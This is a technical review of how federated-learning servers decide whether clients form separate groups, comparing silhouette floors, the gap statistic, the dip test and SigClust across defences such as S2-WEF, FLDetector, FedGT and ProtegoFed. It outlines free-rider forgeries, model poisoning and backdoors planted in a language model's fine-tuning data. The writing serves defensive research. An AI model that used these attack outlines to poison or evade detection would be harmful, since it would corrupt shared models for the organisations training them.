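The silhouette still compares well with similar scores. *Clustering with the Average Silhouette Width* (2019) notes that it did very well in a large comparison of such measures and isn't tied to any one clustering method. But comparing groupings is easier than deciding whether to group the data at all.

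### An attacker in a group of its own

Rousseeuw warns that one distant outlier is enough to produce a high average silhouette. If seven clients are identical and an eighth is far away, the seven each score 1, the eighth scores 0 by convention, and the average is 7/8, or about 0.88. With $n$ clients, the average approaches $(n-1)/n$ as the outlier moves farther away, which is 0.90 for ten clients. The outlier could be an attacker or an honest client with unusual data, such as the only children's hospital in the federation.

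When the outlier is closer, its silhouette of zero can make the wrong split score higher. An earlier example had nine honest clients with scores of 1 to 9 and one attacker at 12.5. Isolating the attacker gives an average silhouette of 0.43, but cutting between 5 and 6 gives 0.50. A server that chose the split with the higher average would therefore group the attacker with four honest clients.

The result depends on how one-member groups are scored. The *index.S* function in Walesiak and Dudek's R package clusterSim lets the user give a lone client a silhouette of 1 instead of 0. The split that isolates the attacker then scores 0.53 and is chosen. With ten clients, this setting changes the average by 0.10, so a server operator who uses a fixed minimum score needs to know which convention the software follows.

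Averaging within each group first, and then over the two groups, gives small groups more weight, so a badly scattered small group still lowers the score when the honest majority is large. But if a lone client scores zero, the average is at most 0.50 whenever one group has a single member. For the attacker at 12.5, it would be 0.24.

### S2-WEF

Nakamura uses a minimum silhouette score in S2-WEF, a method for finding free-riders in small federations of organisations. The method evaluates each round separately, so a client's honest training in early rounds cannot hide later free-riding.

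S2-WEF requires each client to send a record of its training along with its update, and it does not cluster the updates themselves. The record, called the weight evolving frequency (WEF) matrix, has one entry for every weight in the second-to-last layer. After each local training step, the client adds 1 to the entries of the weights that changed by more than the average amount. A free-rider has to forge this matrix. In the simplest forgery, every entry is either 0 or the total number of steps, because the client made a single fake change to the model.

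A more careful free-rider can use the "camouflage" attack, which Nakamura designed to defeat the earlier method WEF-defense. The client divides the last change in the global model into as many parts as there are training steps. It then adds the parts one at a time, with a little random noise, and counts which weights changed most. The resulting table looks much more like one from real training.

The server computes two scores for each client. The first is similarity to a known forgery. The server has already broadcast the last two global models, so it can construct the table that a free-rider would submit if it simply repeated the difference between them. With $F_i$ for the client's table and $F_g$ for the simulated one, the score is

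$$\gamma_i = \frac{\cos(F_i, F_g)}{\lVert F_i - F_g \rVert + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The score is high when the two tables have the same pattern and nearly the same values.

The second score measures how much a client's table deviates from the other clients' tables. It uses three values: the table's average Euclidean distance to the other tables, its average cosine similarity to them, and its average entry. For each value, the server takes the absolute difference between the client's value and the average across all clients, then divides it by the sum of these differences across all clients. The deviation score is the sum of the three resulting shares, so with ten clients it averages 0.3.

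The server then puts both scores on one scale with the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), so that a typical client lies near the point (0, 0). It decides in three steps:

1. Ward's rule divides the clients into two groups. If the average silhouette is below 0.40, the server treats all clients as one group and flags nobody.
2. Otherwise the server singles out the group whose centre is farther from (0, 0) as the suspicious cluster.
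3. The members of the suspicious cluster then "vote". The server checks how many of them have a similarity score more than five MADs above the median, and how many have a deviation score within 0.05 of the highest in the round. If at least half of the members pass either check, the server flags the whole cluster. If not, it flags nobody.

The 0.05 margin applies to ten clients and shrinks as the number of clients grows. The server leaves the flagged clients out of that round's average, but they still receive the new global model.

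The vote can reject a large accidental cluster, but it offers little protection to a single honest client that happens to look unusual. A client passes the second check if its deviation score is within 0.05 of the highest, so the client with the highest score always passes. If the suspicious cluster has at most two members, including this one, at least half of them have passed and the vote confirms the cluster automatically.

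### How S2-WEF performed

Nakamura tested S2-WEF on handwritten digits (MNIST), census records (Adult), CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes. The ten clients had either similar data or a Dirichlet split with a parameter of 0.5. Training lasted 50 to 100 rounds. All clients trained honestly for the first two rounds, and then one became a free-rider for the rest. The four datasets, two data splits, and five attacks made 40 settings, and Nakamura ran each with five random seeds.

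S2-WEF's average F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was at least 0.90 in 39 of the 40 settings. Nakamura also ran WEF-defense using only the current round's table. On CIFAR-10 with uneven data, it scored 0 against both the camouflage attack and the attack that repeats the last global change, while S2-WEF scored 0.984 against each.

However, F1 scores from this design are a poor measure of false alarms, because only the first two rounds have no free-rider. On the digits and the census records, WEF-defense often scored 0.980 with no variation between seeds. A detector that always flags exactly one client would get this score if it caught the free-rider in all 48 rounds after the switch and flagged an honest client in each of the first two. WEF-defense does flag at least one client every round, because the highest deviation score always passes the check it uses.

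Nakamura ran S2-WEF separately with no free-riders at all. The table shows the share of honest clients that the server flagged:

| Data | Clustering and silhouette floor only | With the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Census records (Adult) | 17.6% | 8.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 17.8% | 9.7% |

The first column shows how well a floor of 0.40 works for two statistics and ten clients. The server flagged an average of almost 1.8 honest clients per round. If it never flagged more than five at once, the split must have passed the floor in at least a third of the rounds, although there were no free-riders to find. With the vote, the server still excluded nearly one honest client per round. This hardly affected the shared model on CIFAR-10, which reached 90.1% accuracy compared with 90.3% without a defence, but a client wrongly called a free-rider may care more about the accusation than about the model.

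Nakamura varied the threshold for the similarity score but reported no tests of other silhouette floors. The complete method gave almost the same results when the similarity threshold was one to five MADs above the median. Its recall on the census records fell to 67% when the threshold was ten MADs above the median and three of the ten clients were free-riders.

### Two scores for two kinds of forgery

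The two scores catch different attacks. Nakamura compared the complete method with versions that use only part of it, against the camouflage attack and against free-riders who add random noise to the global model and return it. The table shows recall:

| Version | Census, camouflage | Census, noise | CIFAR-10, camouflage | CIFAR-10, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation score only | 0% | 100% | 86% | 100% |
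| Similarity score only | 99.6% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering on both scores | 95.4% | 87.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Clustering and vote | 95.4% | 87.9% | 100% | 100% |

Clustering on both scores worked against either attack but slightly lowered recall on the census records. The vote did not lower recall in any of the four tests.

The lowest F1 score among the 40 settings, an average of 0.861 over five seeds, came from the noise attack on the census records with uneven data. Nakamura traced it to one seed, in which the server flagged an honest client whose table happened to resemble the simulated forgery. The average and standard deviation (0.265) fit four runs with an F1 of about 0.98 and one with about 0.39.

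The false alarm also seems to have helped the real free-rider avoid detection. The recall of 87.9% in the table above had a standard deviation of 27 percentage points, which fits four perfect runs and one in which the server caught the free-rider only about 40% of the time. In the rounds where the server missed the free-rider, the honest client was probably the more extreme outlier, so it formed the suspicious cluster and the free-rider was grouped with the majority.

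With one free-rider among ten clients, a correct split leaves the suspicious cluster with a single member, whose silhouette is zero. The other nine must average at least 0.44 for the split to reach the floor. With five clients, the smallest federation that Nakamura tested, the other four must average 0.50. S2-WEF passed this test easily on CIFAR-10, where its recall was 100% with 5 to 50 clients. If the data were less even across clients, honest clients would be more spread out, and the server might find only one group and miss the free-rider.

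Detection stayed accurate when Nakamura raised the number of free-riders from one to four out of ten, with F1 scores above 0.95 and recall of at least 97%. Larger suspicious clusters have silhouettes of their own, and free-riders who copy the same global model resemble each other. Nakamura assumes that only one type of attack happens at a time, so these tests don't cover free-riders who use different forgeries.

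### The effect of small datasets

The silhouette can also miss groups that exist. In *Fed-REACT*, Chen, Akram and colleagues (2025) studied 100 honest clients in three groups, each with a different mix of digits that people had written in the air. Every client trained a small classifier, and the server grouped the clients by their classifiers' weights. They then compared two ways to find the number of groups. One chooses the number with the highest silhouette. The other, the "elbow" method, plots the spread within the groups and looks for the number after which further splitting no longer reduces it much.

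The elbow method found three groups at every dataset size, but the silhouette found three only when clients had enough data. Training noise is a likely explanation. Suppose two groups are 2 apart in one direction, and noise separates any two clients by a distance of 1 across many other directions. Then $a$ is 1, $b$ is $\sqrt{1 + 4} \approx 2.24$, and the silhouette is 0.55. If the noise is three times as large, $a$ is 3, $b$ is $\sqrt{9 + 4} \approx 3.61$, and the silhouette is 0.17. The server would then reject the split, even though the groups are as far apart as before. Noise is usually inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so getting back to 0.55 would take about nine times as many examples per client.

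A detector with a fixed floor can therefore miss attacks on clients with little data, even if the same floor works well in a test with more data. The comparison does not show that the elbow method is a better test for attacks, because Chen and colleagues gave the three groups very different data, and the server was looking for the number of groups in a federation that certainly had several.

### Choosing between clusterings in ProtegoFed

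A server can also use the silhouette to decide which of several clusterings to trust. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this to find poisoned training examples. Its clients are honest organisations that fine-tune a language model together, but some of the text they collected contains backdoors planted by malicious users. ProtegoFed therefore clusters each client's training examples before comparing clients.

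Before training starts, each client calculates every example's gradient with respect to one small part of the model, applies the discrete cosine transform and reduces the result to two dimensions. It clusters the examples twice, once with hierarchical clustering into two groups and once with HDBSCAN, and keeps the result with the higher silhouette. If the lower score is below 0.2 and the higher is below 0.4, the client treats all its examples as clean.

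Each client then sends the server the centre of its largest cluster. The server clusters these centres in the same way, takes the centre of the largest group and sends it back to all clients. Each client clusters its examples again with this shared centre included, and trains only on the cluster that contains it. This last step can correct the choice of cluster for a client that has more poisoned examples than clean ones, because the shared centre also depends on the other clients.

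In tests with question-answering data, ProtegoFed found at least 92% of the poisoned examples in the main experiments and reduced the attack success rate to zero. Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The table shows averages over four datasets in which the share of poisoned examples varied between clients, up to a maximum of half:

| Version | Recall | F1 |
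|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 99.5% | 84.4% |
| No silhouette floor | 98.5% | 69.6% |
| Hierarchical clustering only | 99.1% | 76.1% |
| HDBSCAN only | 97.4% | 58.3% |

Recall was high in every version, so nearly all the difference comes from clean examples that the clients discarded. The averages imply a precision of roughly 73% with the floor and 54% without it. Choosing between the two algorithms also worked better than using either alone.

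These results support using a floor, but they don't transfer directly to a server that clusters clients. A ProtegoFed client has hundreds of training examples to cluster, compared with ten points in S2-WEF, and discarding a clean example does much less harm than excluding an honest hospital. ProtegoFed also applies its floors after reducing the data to two dimensions with UMAP, which keeps neighbours close together and can make groups look tighter than they were in the original data, so a floor of 0.4 there isn't equivalent to the same floor on S2-WEF's two scores.

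Zhao and colleagues also ran ProtegoFed on data without any poisoned examples. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on each of the four datasets, for example from 73.1% to 72.3% on one. They take this as a sign that the method seldom misjudges clean data, but they don't report how many clean examples it removed.

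## Other tests for one group against two

A minimum silhouette has to be chosen in advance to suit the numbers of clients and statistics. The gap statistic, which Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie introduced in 2001, instead compares the split of the real clients with splits of artificial data that contain no groups.

### The gap statistic

For each number of clusters $k$, the server runs k-means and records $W_k$, the spread within the clusters. It then generates $B$ artificial datasets. Each has as many points as there are clients, spread evenly at random over the range of the real values. The server clusters these datasets in the same way, which gives a value $W^*_{kb}$ for each dataset $b$, and computes

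$$\mathrm{Gap}(k) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \log W^*_{kb} - \log W_k$$

A large gap means that the real clients form tighter clusters than evenly spread points would. The server chooses the smallest $k$ for which

$$\mathrm{Gap}(k) \ge \mathrm{Gap}(k+1) - s_{k+1}, \qquad s_{k+1} = \mathrm{sd}_{k+1}\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{B}}$$

where $\mathrm{sd}_{k+1}$ is the standard deviation of $\log W^*_{(k+1)b}$ over the artificial datasets. The margin $s_{k+1}$ stops the server from adding a cluster for an improvement that could be random.

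For a choice between one group and two, the rule is simpler. The server splits the clients only if

$$\log\frac{W_1}{W_2} > \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\log\frac{W^*_{1b}}{W^*_{2b}} + s_2$$

All that matters is the factor by which the split reduces the spread, so multiplying every score by ten changes nothing. The three invented rounds give these factors:

| Round | Spread as one group | Spread as two groups | Factor |
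|---|---|---|---|
| A (two attackers) | 156.9 | 12.5 | 12.6 |
| B (two kinds of honest data) | 108.9 | 7.5 | 14.5 |
| C (no groups) | 82.5 | 20.0 | 4.1 |

Cutting a large set of evenly spread values in half gives a factor of about 4. With only ten random values, chance gaps raise the average factor somewhat, and the margin $s_2$ raises the required factor to very roughly 8. Round C falls well short, so the server keeps it as one group, although it passed a silhouette floor of 0.40. Rounds A and B pass, and round B, which has no attacker, passes more easily.

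Evenly spread reference data are a cautious choice. If the honest scores follow a normal distribution, the best split reduces the spread by a factor of only about 2.75, so a single normal group rarely triggers a split. But one distant client can trigger a split even when every client is honest. If nine clients score 1 to 9 and a tenth scores 40, the factor is 19 and the server finds two clusters.

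The gap statistic can also miss a small group of attackers. With 100 clients, the factor by which splitting them in two must reduce the variance within clusters falls to about 5. Suppose the honest scores are normal and the attackers' scores have the same standard deviation but a mean $D$ standard deviations higher. If attackers make up a share $p$ of the clients, separating them reduces the variance by a factor of about $1 + p(1-p)D^2$. If 28% of clients are malicious, the server finds two clusters only if the attackers' mean is at least about 4.5 standard deviations higher. If 5% are malicious, the difference must be about 9 standard deviations.

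### How FLDetector uses the gap statistic

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, use the gap statistic as an alarm. Their server first predicts what each client will send. In their setting, a client sends the gradient $g_i^t$ of its error on its own data. When the shared model moves from $w_{t-1}$ to $w_t$, an honest client's gradient changes by an amount that depends on the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the gradient varies with the parameters. The server therefore predicts

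$$\hat g_i^{\,t} = g_i^{\,t-1} + \hat H^t (w_t - w_{t-1})$$

It cannot calculate each client's true Hessian, so it estimates a single matrix $\hat H^t$ for all of them. It computes this estimate with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, using the changes in the shared model and the combined update over the last $N$ rounds.

The prediction error is $d_i^t = \lVert \hat g_i^{\,t} - g_i^{\,t} \rVert$. The server divides it by the sum of all clients' errors in that round and averages the result over $N$ rounds, which gives the suspicion score:

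$$s_i^t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=0}^{N-1}\frac{d_i^{\,t-r}}{\sum_j d_j^{\,t-r}}$$

Zhang and colleagues set $N$ to 10. With 100 clients, the average score is always 0.01, whether or not anyone is attacking. If 28 clients turn malicious and their errors become three times as large as the others', their scores rise towards 0.019 and the honest clients' scores fall towards 0.006.

In every round from the 50th on, the server applies the gap statistic to these scores, with 20 artificial datasets and at most ten clusters. If it finds one cluster, training continues. If it finds more than one, the server runs k-means with exactly two groups, removes the group with the higher average score and restarts training. Detection then ends, so any attacker in the lower-scoring group stays in training.

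Zhang and colleagues claim to prove that, with IID data and a small enough learning rate, a client that reverses every update has a higher expected score than an honest client. But the proof treats only the client's current update as reversed, and its previous one as honest. That makes the prediction error about twice the length of the gradient. If the client reverses both, as the theorem assumes, the error is only about twice the change in the gradient from one round to the next. The attacker may still have the higher expected score, but the proof does not establish this.

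### What FLDetector catches

Zhang and colleagues tested FLDetector with 28% of clients malicious and moderately skewed data. They used two datasets with 100 clients, and FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, with 300 writers as clients. On FEMNIST the server caught every attacker, and its false positive rate was between 0% and 20%. The results on CIFAR-10 depended on how the server combined the updates during training:

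| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Plain averaging: honest clients flagged | Plain averaging: attackers missed | Median: honest clients flagged | Median: attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted poisoning | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Scaled-up backdoor | 11% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Backdoor divided among clients | 11% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| "A Little Is Enough" | 14% | 36% | 15% | 7% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that detection works better with the median because attackers then distort the combined update less, and the server uses that update to estimate the Hessian.

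The few attackers that FLDetector misses can still do harm. On handwritten digits with plain averaging, it missed three of the 28 clients (11%) that planted a scaled-up backdoor, and the attack still succeeded 99.6% of the time. Removing most attackers was enough when the median replaced the average. On CIFAR-10, the "A Little Is Enough" attack succeeded 95.2% of the time without FLDetector and 1.8% with it.

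The Hessian term matters most against this attack. On FEMNIST with the median, a version that predicted the same update as in the previous round classified 26% of clients correctly, while the full method classified all of them correctly. Against the scaled-up backdoor on CIFAR-10 with plain averaging, a version that scored only the length of each update did better than the full method (96% against 88%).

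These experiments do not measure false alarms in a federation without attackers. Zhang and colleagues' "no attack" figures come from training without a detector on only the honest clients, 72% of the total. False alarms matter because the alarm runs in every round, and a single false alarm permanently removes honest clients. On the digits it runs for about 950 rounds, which contain 95 separate ten-round windows. If each window had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one during training would be about 62%.

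An honest client with unusual data could also have a high score in every round, because the server predicts its updates with a Hessian estimated from all clients. Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, write that FLDetector cannot work with highly heterogeneous data and works poorly against large numbers of attackers. In Zhang and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 tests, detection got worse beyond a certain level of data skew, and also once more than 20 of the 100 clients used the "A Little Is Enough" attack or more than 30 used untargeted poisoning.

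Gabrielli and colleagues' own defence, FLANDERS, also predicts what each client will send, but it does not test for an attack. In its main version, the server keeps a fixed number of clients with the smallest prediction errors. In one of their worked examples, it keeps two of the four clients in the round, so it would discard half of them even if all four were honest.

### Whether FLDetector should use two groups

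In *Defending Federated Learning Against Model Poisoning Attacks*, a master's thesis at the University of Windsor, Aloran (2024) argues that FLDetector removes honest clients because it always forms two clusters, even when two is not the best number. This is only partly right, because in Zhang and colleagues' algorithm the server does not split the clients when the gap statistic indicates one cluster. When it indicates three or more, the server still forms two.

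Aloran proposes using the number of clusters given by the gap statistic, then treating the cluster with the lowest average score as honest and all the others as malicious. This can cause more false alarms. Suppose four honest clients score 1, 2, 2 and 3, three honest clients with unusual data score 6, 6 and 7, and three attackers score 20, 21 and 22. FLDetector's two-way split removes only the attackers. The gap statistic gives three clusters, so Aloran's rule would also remove the three clients with unusual data.

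If each client has a single score and k-means finds the best clusters, going from two clusters to three can shrink the lowest cluster but cannot enlarge it, so it never brings back an honest client that the two-way split excluded. To keep more honest clients, a server would need a different rule for labelling the middle cluster.

### FedGT: testing groups of clients

FLDetector needs to read every client's update. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) keeps some of the protection of secure aggregation by testing overlapping groups of clients. The server sees only the combined model of each group and infers which clients are malicious from the pattern of suspicious groups.

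Suppose clients 1, 2 and 4 form one group and clients 2, 3 and 5 form another. If only the first group looks suspicious, then clients 2, 3 and 5 are probably honest, and the attacker is client 1, client 4 or both. In the main experiments, 15 clients formed eight groups of four. The server could not isolate the total of fewer than four clients, however it combined the eight models.

The server describes each group with two numbers, the group model's performance on the server's 100 validation examples and the first principal component of the model's output layer. A group of four can contain zero to four malicious clients, so the server runs k-means with up to five clusters, ideally one for each possible number of attackers.

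To choose the number of clusters, the server needs two scores. If the highest silhouette is below a threshold, it treats all groups as one cluster and flags nobody. Otherwise it picks the number of clusters with the highest Dunn index, which Xhemrishi and colleagues define as

$$\frac{\text{smallest squared distance between two cluster centres}}{\text{largest squared distance between two points in the same cluster}}$$

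The Dunn index is used because it works better than the silhouette when there are few points per cluster. However, it needs at least two centres, so it cannot return a single cluster. In round A, the centres are 9.5 apart and the widest cluster runs from 1 to 5, so the index is 9.5²/4² = 5.6. With three clusters it is 1.1, because k-means has to split the honest clients, so the server would correctly choose two clusters.

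The silhouette threshold is 0.6 for digits and CIFAR-10, compared with 0.40 in Nakamura's free-rider detector. The two are not directly comparable, because Xhemrishi and colleagues calculate the silhouette from squared distances, which raises the score of any reasonable split. Cutting Round C's evenly spaced scores in half gives a silhouette of 0.56 with ordinary distances and 0.75 with squared ones, so a server with a threshold of 0.6 would not treat them as one cluster. If it allowed up to five clusters, it would choose five pairs, because their Dunn index is 4.0, compared with 1.6 for two halves. FedGT clusters two numbers per group, which usually lowers the silhouette, but it does not rescale them. If one varies much more than the other, the points lie almost on a line.

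After clustering the groups, the server marks those in the best-performing cluster as clean and all others as contaminated. It then computes the probability that each client is malicious, assuming that 5% of the group tests are wrong. If every group contains an attacker, the server still marks the best cluster as clean. Xhemrishi and colleagues chose the groups so that, with five attackers among 15 clients, every group would contain an attacker at most 20% of the time.

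One test of FedGT used clients that labelled horses as deer in CIFAR-10. With five attackers, the model mistook horses for deer 38.4% of the time without a defence and 5.3% with FedGT. In the ideal case, where the server knew the attackers and removed only them, the rate was 3.7%. FedGT's overall accuracy was 76.5%, against 80.5% in the ideal case, probably because it also removed honest clients. A second version, which flags exactly as many clients as it estimates to be malicious, lost only one point of accuracy but let the attack succeed 18.6% of the time.

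When nobody attacked, both versions came within half a percentage point of normal accuracy on CIFAR-10. The server ran the test only once, in the fifth round, so these results give little evidence of how many false alarms testing every round would cause. An attacker who behaved honestly until after the test would escape detection.

Results differed on ISIC2019, a set of skin lesion images in which clients had data from different imaging systems. Here Xhemrishi and colleagues lowered the silhouette threshold to 0, so the test depended only on the Dunn index and the server in effect always found several clusters. When some clients labelled melanomas as moles, 19.5% of the group tests were wrong. Without attackers, overall accuracy was 62.9% and 60.7% for the two versions, compared with 63.3% with no defence.

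The model also mistook fewer melanomas for moles than it did without a defence. Xhemrishi and colleagues attribute this to removing honest clients whose unusual data had pushed the model towards certain labels. They say FedGT needs no tuning, but the silhouette threshold had to change with the dataset, and a server cannot see how uneven its clients' data are.

### Counting clusters with spectral clustering

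Several defences use simpler rules that need no artificial data. FLAegis finds the number of clusters with spectral clustering, which treats clients as points in a network and their similarities as the strength of the links between them. If $W$ is the table of similarities and $D$ is a diagonal matrix that holds each client's total similarity to all clients, the method computes the eigenvalues of

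$$L = D - W$$

One eigenvalue is always 0. If the network consists of two groups with no links between them, a second eigenvalue is also 0. The usual rule therefore estimates the number of groups by counting the small eigenvalues before the first large jump. Mármol Campos and colleagues do not state which rule they use.

Suppose ten clients form two groups of five, with a similarity of 1 within each group. If the similarity between the groups is 0.1, the eigenvalues are 0, 1 and eight values of 5.5, so the largest jump comes after the second and the server finds two clusters. If the similarity between the groups is 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0, 9 and eight values of 9.5, so the largest jump comes after the first and the server finds one cluster. The number of clusters it finds depends heavily on how it measures similarity. FLAegis replaces model weights with symbols that are meant to enlarge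 small differences.

FLAegis can return one cluster, but it often returns more when all clients are honest. In the runs without attackers, it classified 76% to 82% of the 50 clients correctly, so it wrongly flagged the other 18% to 24%, or about 9 to 12 clients per round on average. It can flag at most half of the clients in a round, so it must have split them in at least a third of the rounds.

FLAegis detected malicious clients perfectly under several attacks, but not under "min-max" and "min-sum", which adjust malicious updates to stay close to honest ones. When 10% of clients used either attack, FLAegis classified only 73% of clients correctly, compared with the 90% a server would score by never flagging anyone. The final model still reached about 83% accuracy because FLAegis combines the remaining updates with a robust rule. Plain averaging without attackers reached 84.5%.

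### A penalty for the second cluster

*FedSV* (Otmani, El-Azouzi and Labatut, 2025) applies a fixed penalty for adding a cluster. The server scores each client by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. If clients join the model one by one, a client's Shapley value is how much it improves the model's performance on test data when it joins, averaged over all possible joining orders. The exact calculation takes too long with 20 clients, so the server estimates the value from a sample of orders and averages the result over rounds.

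The server then finds the best two-way split of these values. It accepts the split, and keeps only the clients with higher values, if

$$W_2 \le W_1 - \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty. Otherwise it keeps everyone.

This rule depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose 12 honest clients each have a Shapley value of 0.08 and eight attackers each have a value of 0. A perfect split reduces the spread by only 0.031, so any penalty above that would make the server miss the attack. Otmani and colleagues allow $\lambda$ to range from −1 to 1. They also give a second, non-equivalent form of the condition, $W_2 \le (1-\lambda)W_1$, which does not depend on scale. With this form, a penalty between 0.76 and 0.92 would accept the splits in rounds A and B and reject the one in round C.

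Otmani and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0 in their experiments. Splitting a set of numbers never increases the spread, so with this setting the server always accepts the split and excludes someone. This did no visible harm in the tests, where 4 to 10 of the 20 clients reversed the signs of their weights and FedSV stayed close to the accuracy of a model trained without those clients. But each honest client had data for only three of the ten digits. In a round without attackers, the same rule would have excluded the honest clients that contributed least to the test score.

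### The largest gap between sorted scores

When each client has one score, the server can also sort the scores and measure the largest gap between neighbours. It concludes that there are two groups if this gap is a large enough part of the range. In round A, the largest gap, from 5 to 12, is 58% of the range. In round B, the largest gap is 44%, and in round C every gap is 11%.

The gap needed to suggest two groups depends on the number of clients. For ten scores drawn uniformly at random, the largest gap averages 31% of the range, and for 100 scores it averages 5%. A gap as large as the one in round B appears by chance in about 8% of rounds with ten such scores, and one as large as in round A in about 0.8%. A fixed rule such as "split if the gap is more than a third of the range" would therefore raise many false alarms with ten clients and be far too strict with a hundred. Long-tailed scores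 are also a problem because their largest gap is usually next to the most extreme client.

Lesaignoux and colleagues needed a rule that takes little computation for a different reason. Their server has to prove to outsiders that it filtered the clients correctly, without revealing the updates, and proving even that a list was sorted correctly takes a lot of computation. They therefore compare each update with the average of all updates and exclude clients whose cosine similarity is below a threshold. With a fixed threshold, every client can pass. One version instead uses the average similarity as the threshold, which excludes at least one client in every round unless all similarities are equal.

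They warn that always splitting the clients could exclude up to half of the honest ones, and they offer an optional check for whether one cluster would be better. When the threshold is the average similarity, the server can exclude more than half. For example, if six of ten honest clients have a similarity of 0.80 and the other four have 0.95, the average is 0.86 and the server excludes the six. Their accuracy experiments used only the fixed threshold, without the optional check, so the results do not show how well the check would work. On FEMNIST, the fixed threshold alone classified every client correctly under five of six attacks.

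### Tests with a stated error rate

Unlike these rules, a statistical test lets the server know how often it will split clients who form a single group, as long as the test's assumptions hold. The test starts from a null hypothesis, such as "all clients belong to one group", and calculates the probability of data at least as extreme as the current round's if that hypothesis were true. If this probability, the p-value, is below a chosen level such as 5%, the server accepts that there are two groups.

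Hartigan's dip test, from 1985, tests the null hypothesis that the scores come from a single-peaked distribution. The dip is the largest vertical distance between the cumulative distribution of the scores and that of the closest single-peaked distribution. The p-value is the share of random samples from a uniform distribution that have a dip at least as large. A single-peaked distribution may be skewed or have long tails, so one honest client with an extreme score will not trigger the test, although it can easily trigger the gap statistic.

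For the same reason, the dip test is poor at finding a few attackers. If the honest scores have a single peak and a share $p$ of the clients has much higher scores, the dip is about $p/2$, no matter how much higher those scores are. With 100 clients, the dip has to be about 0.05 to be significant at the 5% level. Ten attackers produce a dip of about that size, but five produce only 0.025, which is normal for a single group. Small federations require a larger dip. With ten clients it has to be roughly 0.14, and two attackers produce at most 0.10. The test also works only on one score per client.

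SigClust (Liu, Hayes, Nobel and Marron, 2008) can use many statistics at once. Its null hypothesis is that all clients come from one multivariate normal distribution. The test runs k-means with two groups and computes $W_2/W_1$, the inverse of the factor that matters for the gap statistic. It then simulates many datasets from a normal distribution with a similar covariance matrix and counts how many give a ratio at least as low. The ratio is 0.08 in round A, 0.07 in round B and 0.24 in round C, compared with about 0.36 for a large normal sample in one dimension.

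If honest clients' scores do not follow a normal distribution, SigClust can find two clusters where there are none. For example, a hundred evenly spread scores have a ratio of about 0.25, which is unusually low for a normal sample of that size, so the test would usually reject a single group. Suspicion scores and distances are also often skewed, because they cannot be negative. With only ten clients, the test can miss two real clusters, because the ratio varies so much by chance that only a very clear split is significant. The server also has too little data to estimate the covariance matrix or to check whether the scores are normal.

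Also, the stated error rate applies only to a single test. A server that tests at the 5% level in each of 100 rounds should expect about five false alarms, even if every assumption holds. To keep the chance of any false alarm during training below 5%, it could test at the 0.05% level in each round, but this makes attacks harder to detect. The server would also need at least 2,000 simulated datasets per round, because a p-value from 1,000 simulations cannot be lower than about 0.1%.

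| Test | Null hypothesis | What someone must set | Can it return one cluster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap statistic, as in FLDetector | Scores spread evenly over their range | Number of artificial datasets and maximum number of clusters | Yes |
| Silhouette threshold, then Dunn index (FedGT) | None | Silhouette threshold | Yes at 0.6, in effect never at 0 |
| Dunn index alone | None | Maximum number of clusters | No |
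| Spectral clustering (FLAegis) | None | Similarity measure and rule for counting eigenvalues | Yes |
| Penalty for a second cluster (FedSV) | None | Penalty | Yes, but not at the penalty of 0 used in the experiments |
| Largest gap between sorted scores | None, or scores spread evenly over their range | Minimum gap, which depends on the number of clients | Yes |
| Fixed similarity threshold (Lesaignoux and colleagues) | None | Threshold | Yes, if every client passes |
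| Average similarity as the threshold | None | Nothing | Only if all similarities are equal |
| Dip test | Scores have a single peak | Error rate | Yes |
| SigClust | One multivariate normal distribution | Error rate and number of simulations | Yes |

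## Deciding which group is suspicious and what to do with it

A validity test can show that clients form two groups, but not which group is malicious. To decide that, the server needs a labelling rule, and each common rule relies on an assumption that attackers or unusual data can violate.

### The smaller group

FLAegis and many other defences label the smaller group malicious. This is correct if most clients are honest and the split separates them perfectly from the attackers. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) uses a stricter rule to find poisoned training examples. Clean examples with the same label tended to split into two groups of about equal size, so the method can call a group poisoned only if it is smaller than the largest share an attacker could plausibly control.

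The rule fails when random sampling gives the attackers a majority in one round. With 40% of clients malicious and 20 drawn per round, the binomial distribution gives a 13% chance of a malicious majority and a 12% chance of a tie. Even a server with perfect clustering would therefore discard every honest client in about 13 of 100 rounds. *DROP* (2025) puts the chance of a malicious majority at about a third, but its formula uses an upper bound as a lower bound. With only 10% of clients malicious, the same formula would make a malicious majority almost certain.

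### The group farther from the centre

Other methods measure how far each group lies from a reference point. S2-WEF uses the median client as the reference, then lets the suspicious cluster's members vote. FLDetector picks the group with the higher average prediction error. Both assume that attackers deviate more than honest clients.

With non-IID data, honest clients also lie far from one another, as plots in *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme* (2023) show for label-flipping. Attackers can also deviate less than honest clients. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested FLDetector against a backdoor version of "A Little Is Enough", with 20 attackers among 100 clients. On three image datasets, it separated the two groups perfectly but flagged the 80 honest clients instead of the attackers, probably because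 the attackers' carefully computed updates were easier to predict than honest ones. FLDetector's original tests on CIFAR-10 showed no such reversal under this kind of attack, so a rule for choosing the suspicious group can work in one setup and fail in another.

### Distance to the model or radius of the data

*Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (Kamiguchi and Nishio, 2026) compares two ways to choose the group to exclude. The clients are 100 network gateways that learn what normal traffic looks like. Some gateways serve devices infected with malware, so their training data contain unlabelled attack traffic.

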